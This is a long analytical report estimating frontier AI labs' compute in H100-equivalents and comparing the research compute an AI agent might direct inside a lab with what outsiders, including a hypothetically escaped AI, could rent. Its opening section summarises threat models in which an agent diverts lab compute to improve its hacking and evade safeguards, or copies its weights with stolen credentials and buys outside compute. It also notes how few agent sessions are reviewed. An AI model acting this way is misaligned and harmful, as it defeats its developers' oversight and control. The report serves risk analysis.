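# Frontier labs' research compute compared with the compute outsiders can buy

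## The comparison and its common unit

A few companies control unusually large amounts of the computing needed to develop advanced AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, covers five of these frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). By Epoch AI's median estimates, each had computing capacity, or compute, equivalent to roughly 0.6 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025. Some of this compute serves paying customers and other users. The rest is research compute, which the labs use to run experiments, train models, generate data and run their own models internally.

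Labs have begun to let AI systems direct some of their research. This report compares the research compute a lab might let such a system control with the compute somebody outside the labs could get, expressed as a ratio. The outsider might be a student with a credit card, a start-up, a university group, a government, or an AI system that has escaped from its developer. The ratio varies by orders of magnitude between these outsiders and also depends on how much compute the lab hands over, so it means little unless both are specified.

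Much of the interest comes from people who study misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes how labs are delegating research to AI agents, starting with the work itself, then its review, and eventually the decisions. The report cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still set the broad direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. But Pistillo and colleagues expect that agents may soon choose which experiments to run, scale them up and approve costly training runs. An agent with that authority could use compute against the company's interests, for example by funding research into its own hacking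 ability so that it can better evade the company's safeguards.

Such a system could instead leave the lab. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, includes a threat model in which a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and accumulates resources, of which compute is listed first. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, the agent gets compute both inside and outside the lab. It submits legitimate-looking requests for more of the lab's own compute, then uses compromised credentials to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside cloud, and pays for more capacity with cryptocurrency earned from automated bug bounties.

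The ratio compares the compute available through those two routes. If the inside allocation is a thousand times larger than anything within reach outside, an escaped copy would have far less to work with than one that stayed, and controls on internal allocation deserve more attention than the rental market does. If the two are close, the system loses little by leaving. However, the inside figure counts compute that an agent openly directs to work the lab wants done. The amount it could divert unnoticed is presumably smaller, perhaps much smaller, although review is limited. Pistillo and colleagues read OpenAI's reports as showing that only 0.001 to 0.01 percent of its internal coding agents' sessions were sent for review.

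### Chips, clusters and rental

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Nvidia's AI chips are called graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's are called TPUs, and Amazon's are called Trainium. Nvidia's H100 GPUs usually come eight to a server. A cluster is a set of servers connected by a network fast enough for them to work on a single job.

To train a model, chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's weights a little at each step, often for weeks. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a large model released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Answering a customer's chatbot question requires inference, as does every step an AI agent takes inside the lab, so a lab with many research agents also needs inference capacity for its own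 use.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. They rent it from cloud providers, as an outsider would, though on very different terms. An outsider can rent on-demand capacity by the hour with no commitment. Spot capacity is spare GPUs rented at a changing price, and the provider can take them back at short notice. Reserved capacity requires a commitment of months or years, and the customer usually pays whether or not the chips are used. Reserved contracts make up most of the market by value, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry and also arranges some of these deals. In its survey, the price of a one-year H100 contract was $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, when on-demand capacity was sold out for all GPU types.

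### The ratio

The comparison needs one fraction:

ratio = (lab's total H100e × research share × share granted) ÷ outside H100e

Here H100e, short for H100-equivalent, is the amount of any AI chip that matches the peak speed of one H100. The research share is the fraction of the lab's compute that does not serve customers. The share granted is the fraction of that research compute which an AI system may direct. The bottom of the fraction has its own rule:

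outside H100e = the smaller of (H100e available) and (annual budget ÷ (8,760 × hourly price))

A year has 8,760 hours, so the second quantity is the number of H100s that a budget can keep running all year. The rule takes the smaller of the two quantities because a buyer can rent only chips that are both available and within budget. Where a government or university provides supercomputer time at no charge, only availability limits how much compute a user can get.

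A hypothetical lab with 1 million H100e devotes half to research and lets an AI system direct a tenth of that half, or 50,000 H100e. An outsider with $10 million a year can afford about 486 H100s at $2.35 an hour, so the ratio of the AI system's compute to the outsider's is about 103. If the outsider can find only 64 H100s to rent, the ratio rises to about 780, even though the lab and the budget are unchanged.

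The terms in the numerator are multiplied together, so an error in any of them changes the ratio proportionally. A lab's total compute might be uncertain by a factor of two, but the share granted could be anywhere from 1 percent to nearly all of it, and that range alone changes the ratio about a hundredfold.

### Chips and power into H100e

The H100's specified peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second (teraFLOP/s) in an 8-bit number format. To convert another chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides that chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed because it understands that the format is widely used for inference and for training at major labs. The choice of format seldom changes the result much, because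 doubling the width of the numbers usually halves peak speed on both the H100 and its rivals.

Estimates for Chinese chips involve more guesswork. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for its Ascend 910C, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes the chip's 8-bit speed is about twice its 16-bit speed, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second. On that assumption, one 910C equals roughly 0.76 to 0.81 H100e.

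Labs and governments often state capacity in megawatts or gigawatts, and converting those figures depends on which chips draw the power. Epoch AI divides the power of a common server design by the number of GPUs in it, which gives 1,275 watts for an H100. It then adds about 14 percent for other computing equipment such as networking, for a total of 1,453 watts. The table applies the same kind of arithmetic to newer chips.

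| Chip | H100e per chip | Watts of IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1.00 | 1,453 | about 690 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2.53 | 2,090 | about 1,210 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 | about 750 |

A gigawatt therefore powers about 690,000 H100e if all the chips are H100s, and 1.2 million if they are GB200s. Based on Epoch AI's figures, it powers about 945,000 H100e with the mix of Nvidia chips in service at the end of 2025, and about 1 million with Google's recent TPUs. An estimate of H100e based only on gigawatts can be off by a factor of about 1.7, before any other errors.

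The table uses IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment. A whole data centre draws more because of cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI allows for facility power of 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. One gigawatt at the site meter would then support only about 560,000 to 860,000 H100e of the late-2025 Nvidia mix. Some published figures use a narrower measure than IT power, the rated power of the bare chips. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) that over 15 million H100e needed over 10 gigawatts. That works out at about 1,500 H100e per megawatt, well above anything in the table, probably because Epoch AI bases the power figures in its chip sales data on the chips' rated maximum. Epoch AI says a whole data centre draws roughly twice that, which would lower the figure to about 750 H100e per megawatt, a plausible value for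 facility power.

### Money into H100-years, and H100-years into operations

Money buys time on chips, so the natural unit is the H100-year, or one H100 running for a year (8,760 hours). At $2.35 an hour, an H100-year costs $20,586, so $1 million a year keeps about 49 H100s running.

The result depends closely on the rental price, which has risen. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article on figures from the price tracker Silicon Data, reports that H100 rental rose from just under $2 an hour in January to near $3 by August. At $3, the same million pays for 38 H100s. Nebius, a neocloud (a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips), set its on-demand H100 price at $4.50 from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At that price, an H100-year costs $39,420 and the million pays for 25. The $4.50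 price buys flexibility that the $2.35 one-year commitment doesn't, so either price can be right, depending on the buyer.

These prices are for actual H100s, and an outsider may well rent something newer. In a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025, which Epoch AI uses, the H100 cost $1.30 an hour and the GB200 cost $3.30. Since the GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, it also cost about $1.30 per H100e-hour. It is less certain that the two prices still match after the price rises of 2026.

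This report compares compute rather than budgets because a lab gets more compute per dollar than an outsider does. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind probably pays under $1 per H100e-hour, since it runs mostly Google's own TPUs and pays no cloud company's profit margin. At that price, a dollar would buy more than twice the compute it buys an outsider at $2.35, so comparing spending would understate the lab's lead by the same factor.

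The last conversion is into operations, the usual measure of how much work a training run takes. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so an H100 at full speed could perform about 6.2 × 10²² operations in a year. No real job reaches that. Utilization is the fraction achieved, and at an assumed 40 percent an H100-year yields about 2.5 × 10²² operations:

operations = H100-years × 31.5 million seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second × utilization

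The 40 percent utilization is a round assumption. Epoch AI does not model utilization, and its lab totals count all available chips, including idle ones. At 30 percent the yield drops to 1.9 × 10²², and at 50 percent it rises to 3.1 × 10²². The peak speed for 16-bit numbers is about half the peak used in the formula, so a 16-bit job running at 40 percent of its own peak reaches about 20 percent of the formula's figure.

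Utilization cancels out of the ratio if both sides achieve the same rate. If a lab achieves 40 percent utilization and an outsider achieves 20 percent, the lab's advantage in work done is twice its advantage in H100e.

### Where the common unit misleads

A lab's total is the number of chips it has on a given date, which is easily confused with the use it gets from them over a year. These totals have been growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A fleet that quadruples steadily over a year and reaches 1 million H100e on 31 December has supplied only about 540,000 H100-years during that year. If the growth continues, it will supply nearly 2.2 million in the next. Which of the three figures belongs in the numerator depends on the period the outsider's budget covers. That budget determines the number of H100-years but not the number of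 chips. The $10 million that pays for 486 H100s for a year would also pay for about 5,800 for a month, if anyone would rent out that many so briefly at the same price.

H100e compares chips only by their rated peak arithmetic speed. When a model generates text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory, often limits output more than arithmetic speed does. For that reason, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI progress, switches from processing speed to memory bandwidth when it works out how much compute research agents need. The H200 counts as exactly 1.00 H100e because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more and faster memory, and Nebius charges 20 percent more for it. H100e works well for comparing amounts that differ by factors of ten or a thousand, but it is a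 poor guide to a difference of 20 percent, particularly for inference.

A larger distortion comes from adding up chips that cannot work together. In a big training run, the chips split up the data and, if the model is large, its layers and calculations too. They have to combine their results after each step before starting the next. Fast links inside a cluster keep that exchange short, but over ordinary internet connections it can take longer than the calculation, leaving chips idle. The amount of compute lost depends on how often the chips have to exchange results, so no single percentage reduction works for every outsider's total.

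Work that splits into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate experiments or a thousand copies of an agent that each fit on one server, runs about as well on scattered machines as in one data center. An H100e count is therefore a fairly accurate measure of outsiders' capacity for that kind of work, but it overstates their capacity for large training runs.

The fairest figure to give alongside any ratio is the largest single cluster each side can use, and here the gap is wide. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found it hard to locate even 64 H100s or H200s for rent, and half the providers it asked were sold out. AI labs were signing four- and five-year deals for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, or about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. At about 2.5 H100e per GB300, the smaller of those clusters comes to some 60,000 H100e. Not all of a lab's chips are in one place, though; Anthropic's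 are spread over several cloud companies' sites. Epoch AI says 1 million H100e could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, at the same time. As a rough check, Llama 3 405B took around twice GPT-4's operations on 16,000 H100s, and 1 million H100e would make 62 clusters of that size. An outsider with 64 GPUs could not feasibly do even one GPT-4-scale run.

### The world total

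Chips sold are not yet chips running, and the difference is large enough to change the size of the whole market. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at that date. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. (An earlier total of more than 15 million sold, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, still circulates; the newer figure supersedes it.)

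A three-month delay greatly reduces the number of chips in operation because the world's stock tripled in 2025, so at any moment a large share of all chips ever sold has only just left the factory. Hard evidence on the delay is scarce. CoreWeave, another neocloud, disclosed an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to "within weeks" by the end of the year. Early in 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months. A single average delay can also mislead. Epoch AI gives an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest go into service at once. If the stock triples annually, assuming that every chip waits a year would imply that a third of all chips are in operation, when the true figure would be 5/9, or about 56 percent. The range of 12 to 16 million is therefore only a reasonable guess.

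Epoch AI's lab totals count operational chips, so the right comparison is with the 12 to 16 million running worldwide. Using the 20 million instead would understate each lab's share. Epoch AI judges that the five labs together probably had less than half of the world's running compute at the end of 2025.

The remainder is a very generous upper bound on what all outsiders together could obtain, because much of it is already used by recommender systems at companies such as Google and Meta, smaller model developers, and services that run openly available models. Renting even 1% of 16 million H100e, or 160,000, would cost about $3.3 billion a year at $2.35 an hour each.

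## Estimating the total compute of a frontier lab

Frontier labs rarely publish how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate a lab's compute from the electrical power of its data centres, the money it spends on computing, or the buildings themselves. These methods rely on different assumptions, so an estimate is more credible when two of them support it. Each method estimates the lab's total compute, including the chips that serve its customers.

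### From disclosed power

OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have published its capacity in gigawatts over several years. Its chief financial officer put its compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures.

Before converting OpenAI's gigawatt figure into H100e, Epoch AI estimates how much IT power the figure represents. It assigns a 90 percent probability that the figure refers to IT power and 10 percent that it refers to facility power, which includes cooling. Epoch AI also allows for error in the figure, which it thinks is more likely too low than too high. After these adjustments, its median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1,950 MW of IT power.

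Epoch AI then estimates which chips draw that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia GPUs on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, and that older chips stay in service. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million of the older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each. H100s would account for 60 percent of the power, so 100 MW of new capacity would count as 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s. Epoch AI divides each amount by the watts per chip to get the number of chips, then converts these counts into H100e and adds them up.

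| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated H100e | H100e per megawatt | Growth in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 515 | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 640 | 3.7 times |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 920 | 4.5 times |

Compute grew faster than power because newer chips perform more operations per watt. In 2025 OpenAI added 1.3 GW and about 1.36 million H100e, or roughly 1,040 H100e per megawatt. The H100 provides about 690 H100e per megawatt and the GB200 about 1,210, so more than half of the new capacity was probably Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200.

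The largest uncertainty in the estimate is what OpenAI meant by "1.9 GW". If it was quoting facility power, the end-2025 total could fall to just over 1 million H100e. The chip mix matters less, although a longer delay between sale and installation would lower the total because the 2025 fleet would have fewer Blackwell chips. Rounding hardly affects the 2025 figure, but it could shift the 2023 figure by a quarter, since 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Overall, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

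The power figures probably also exclude the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including these could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to about 25 percent. Leaving them out makes sense for the ratio, because OpenAI doesn't control them and couldn't reassign them to research.

The power figure for Anthropic comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, describes a memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

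Anthropic's chips are more varied than OpenAI's. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 accounts for about 52 percent of Anthropic's power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs account for the rest, at 977 H100e per megawatt. The blended rate is about 865, so the median of 1.38 GW converts to 1.19 million H100e. The exact mix makes little difference, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate only from 1.30 to 1.11 million.

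### From money spent

If the price of an H100-year is known, dividing a lab's annual compute spending by that price gives an estimate of the lab's average fleet size over the year.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what it paid per hour, but the power estimates make it possible to run the calculation backwards and see whether the implied price is reasonable. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate from 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100e, its average size was:

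(1,743,000 − 386,000) ÷ ln(1,743,000 ÷ 386,000) ≈ 900,000 H100e

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing $16.3 billion by 900,000 H100e × 8,760 hours gives about $2.07 per H100e-hour. If OpenAI instead added the same number of chips every month, the average fleet was about 1.06 million H100e and the price about $1.75.

Both prices are plausible. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and three-year contracts cost $1.30 an hour in August 2025. OpenAI was probably paying for a mixture of old and new contracts, and its bill may include storage and other services. The price check is also evidence against reading the power figure as facility power. Dividing the estimated fleet size by 1.7, the top of Epoch AI's range for facility overhead, would raise the implied price to about $3.50 an hour, which a customer of OpenAI's size is very unlikely to have paid.

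The same calculation works less well for 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion that year, while the power figures imply an average fleet of 214,000 H100e. That works out to about $3.60 per H100e-hour, well above the market price. Either OpenAI had more compute in 2024 than its rounded power figures suggest, or it spent a substantial part of the money on something other than chip-hours.

Epoch AI's own spending model has the same problem. It fits a growth curve to OpenAI's annual spending totals to estimate the rate of spending on 31 December, then divides that rate by rental prices at the time. For 2025 it gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the power model's 1.74 million, but for 2024 it gives 506,000, compared with the power model's 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power model because it needs fewer assumptions. The shape of the growth curve is a particular weakness of the spending model,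 because two companies with the same annual spending can end the year with very different fleets.

Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure, according to the company's IPO prospectus. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, so this figure is much more reliable than the leaked $6.8 billion that Epoch AI used, although the two differ by only 8 percent.

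By either figure, Anthropic spent less than half as much as OpenAI while supposedly having nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and spending concentrated late in the year. The filings support the second explanation. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Later figures imply it spent about $2.9 billion in the final quarter, or 40 percent of the year's total.

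Cheaper chips probably explain part of the gap as well. If Anthropic's fleet grew steadily from 209,000 H100e, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024, to 1.19 million, the audited bill implies about $1.48 per H100e-hour, compared with OpenAI's $2.07. Trainium2 chips and TPUs tend to cost less than Nvidia GPUs. But the implied price would also be low if OpenAI's memo had overstated Anthropic's capacity, and the bill alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Anthropic's power capacity or each chip's share of its fleet could settle the question, but Tom's Hardware reports that the prospectus gives neither.

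Spending is a much weaker guide to the compute of labs inside larger companies. DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mainly use chips that their parent companies own. The parents record those chips as capital spending and then as depreciation over several years, often together with chips that serve other parts of the business.

The line in Alphabet's accounts that comes closest to showing DeepMind's costs is "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025. Most of it appears to be AI research and development, but it also covers salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. If half was spent on compute at under $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind would have had over 1 million H100e for research alone. Epoch AI thinks this figure may be too high and leaves it out of its estimate.

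### From known data centres

Large AI data centres usually have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI looks for these in satellite images and combines what it finds with information from building permits, air-quality permits and company statements.

The cooling equipment gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

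IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

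If the owner hasn't disclosed which chips a data centre uses, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier, then converts the power into H100e. The type of chip makes a large difference. Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data centre by power, at 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws 946 MW but has more compute (1.11 million H100e), because its Nvidia chips perform more operations per watt than Amazon's Trainium2.

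The power estimates usually seem fairly good. Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the comparison figure where one was available, although some of this agreement comes from tuning the model on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

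This method is hard to use for a lab's total mainly because the list of sites is incomplete. As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. The user of a known site may also be secret, or several companies may share the site. Adding up the sites that clearly belong to a lab therefore gives a minimum estimate of its total.

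For SpaceXAI the minimum is close to the total, because almost all its chips were at two sites and the company has disclosed most of the numbers. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 GPUs of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. The two sites total 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds 30,000 to 120,000 for smaller sites and rented capacity, and allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase was already running.

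For Anthropic, the method covers perhaps half of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e, and that a site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had about 200,000 H100e. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported a similar total, with Anthropic using 1 million Trainium2 chips across Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, or about 660,000 H100e at 0.66 H100e per chip. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible even without OpenAI's memo, though these sites give little indication of how far above.

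### The estimates for five labs

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains how it arrives at its ranges. It gives each uncertain input a range of values, draws from those ranges many times and recalculates the total for each draw. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025:

| Lab | Median H100e | 90 percent interval | Top ÷ bottom of interval | Main evidence |
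|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 | Google's fleet and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 | Meta's fleet and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 | Known data centres |

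Epoch AI's documentation lists a slightly different median for SpaceXAI, 635,000, and an upper limit of 787,000. The difference is too small to affect any comparison with an outsider's compute.

The ranges are only as reliable as the judgement used to set them. A range for OpenAI's power is centred on a published number. For DeepMind and Meta, the most important input is the lab's share of its parent company's compute, which neither parent publishes.

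Epoch AI can estimate the chip fleets of the labs' parent companies reasonably well from chip makers' revenue, average prices and other evidence on who bought the chips. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were operating. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. The other half covers DeepMind's research, the consumer versions of Gemini, advertising, search, translation and self-driving cars.

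Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the Cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half:

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Multiplying 3.42 million by 46 percent gives about 1.6 million H100e. The 35 percent figure has some support. Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does, and Anthropic probably used under 1 million H100e to run its models. Gemini for businesses therefore likely used less than half of Cloud's roughly 2 million H100e. The 57 percent figure is harder to defend, and Epoch AI acknowledges "significant guesswork".

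The evidence on Google also conflicts. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research took about 40 percent of all Google's compute, and adding consumer Gemini could bring DeepMind's share above 50 percent. If the other half goes to Cloud, as Google's 50-50 split implies, nothing would be left for Google's advertising systems, which surely use a lot. Either one of these figures is wrong or they measure different things. Google hasn't said whether its split refers to power, money or processing speed.

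Meta's case is similar. It owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were operating. Many of these ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has good reason to give these systems plenty of chips, because they support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommenders. Later that year it hired AI researchers at great expense and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Outside analysts estimate that recommenders use roughly half of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at a median of about 52 percent, with a range of 33 to 81 percent that it acknowledges is "vibe-sy". Including a small addition for rented chips, the median is about 1 million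 H100e.

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind in the table is therefore weak evidence of a real lead. The two intervals mostly overlap, and DeepMind's compute could have been anywhere from just over half to nearly one and a half times OpenAI's median.

### What changed in 2026

These estimates are almost a year old, and the labs have bought a lot of compute since then. Epoch AI has made no formal forecast of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute for the end of 2026, and the best new evidence is financial.

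| Period | OpenAI's compute spending | Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion (reported) | about $2.5 billion (reported) |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion (reported) | $7.33 billion |
| First half of 2026 | not published | $8.95 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | not published | $9.9 billion |
| All of 2026 | $50 billion (planned) | not published |

Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, shows that it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). On 2 November Anthropic added its third-quarter results. The same expense reached $9.9 billion that quarter, up 382 percent from a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos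 por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives a nine-month total of $18.808 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.863 billion, which confirms the third-quarter figure. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the annual rate at close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than its compute. About $5 billion of the quarter's compute came through short-term commitments. According to the filing, quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals, but the filing doesn't give the price. For comparison, Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which are probably equal to about 280,000 H100e. That is roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour.

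If Anthropic paid a similar price for its short-term capacity, it got about 500,000 H100e for the quarter for $5 billion. With the remaining $4.9 billion, it could pay for another 1.1 to 1.5 million at $1.50 to $2 an hour each. On these assumptions, Anthropic had an average of 1.6 to 2 million H100e between July and September, up from about 1.2 million at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI cites considerably higher third-party forecasts, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and takes them to suggest roughly fourfold growth in H100e over the year. If that growth were steady, Anthropic would have averaged about 2.8 million H100e in the third quarter and paid about $1.60 an hour for each. That seems low, given that half the money went on expensive capacity. Growth may be slower than the forecasts suggest, or much of it may come in the final months of the year.

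OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that Epoch AI cites. That budget would come to about $1.80 per H100e-hour if OpenAI's fleet triples from 1.74 million H100e over the year, or about $1.50 if it quadruples. Either is possible because newer chips generally cost less per H100e, but the year's rise in rental prices makes tripling slightly more plausible.

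OpenAI has since raised its long-term compute plan from about $600 billion to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, but no updated figure for 2026 has replaced the $50 billion. OpenAI's financial results only set an upper limit on its compute spending. In the third quarter, it had $10 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to the Russian news article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), so its total costs, including salaries, were about $21 billion. A quarter of the planned $50 billion is $12.5 billion, well below that limit.

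SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, now rents chips to competitors. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e, but Anthropic was renting all of Colossus 1 and possibly some of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million. The Google deal was due to begin in October and would reduce that to around 800,000, not counting a smaller deal with Reflection AI or any new chips at Colossus 2. SpaceX's total fleet more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but SpaceXAI may have ended up with only about a third more compute than it had in December.

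## Separating research compute from the compute that serves customers

A lab's total compute includes the chips that answer its customers, which have to come out before the rest can count as research compute. No frontier lab publishes this split in chips. But enough financial detail has emerged about OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate it in dollars:

research compute = total compute bill − cost of serving paying customers − cost of serving free users

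experimental compute = research compute − cost of final training runs

The first line gives research's share of the bill. Multiplying that share by the lab's total H100e gives its research compute in H100e, provided the lab pays about the same per H100e-hour for research as for serving customers.

### Where each use appears in the accounts

Company accounts sort costs by purpose, so a single compute bill is split across several lines. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has three main cost lines, and all of them include compute.

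| Use of compute | Line in Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|
| Running Claude for paying customers | Cost of revenue |
| Running Claude for free users | Probably sales and marketing |
| Experiments and data generation | Research and development |
| Final training runs | Research and development |
| Internal use of Claude | Research and development |

The research and development line also includes salaries, so it can't be used directly as a measure of research compute. It also doesn't separate experiments from final training runs, whose cost outsiders have to estimate from what they know about each model.

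Anthropic's sales and marketing expense includes a large cost that isn't compute. Amazon and Google resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee, which came to roughly $351 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If Anthropic counted these fees as cost of revenue, as another company might, it would appear to spend more on serving customers than it does.

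### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

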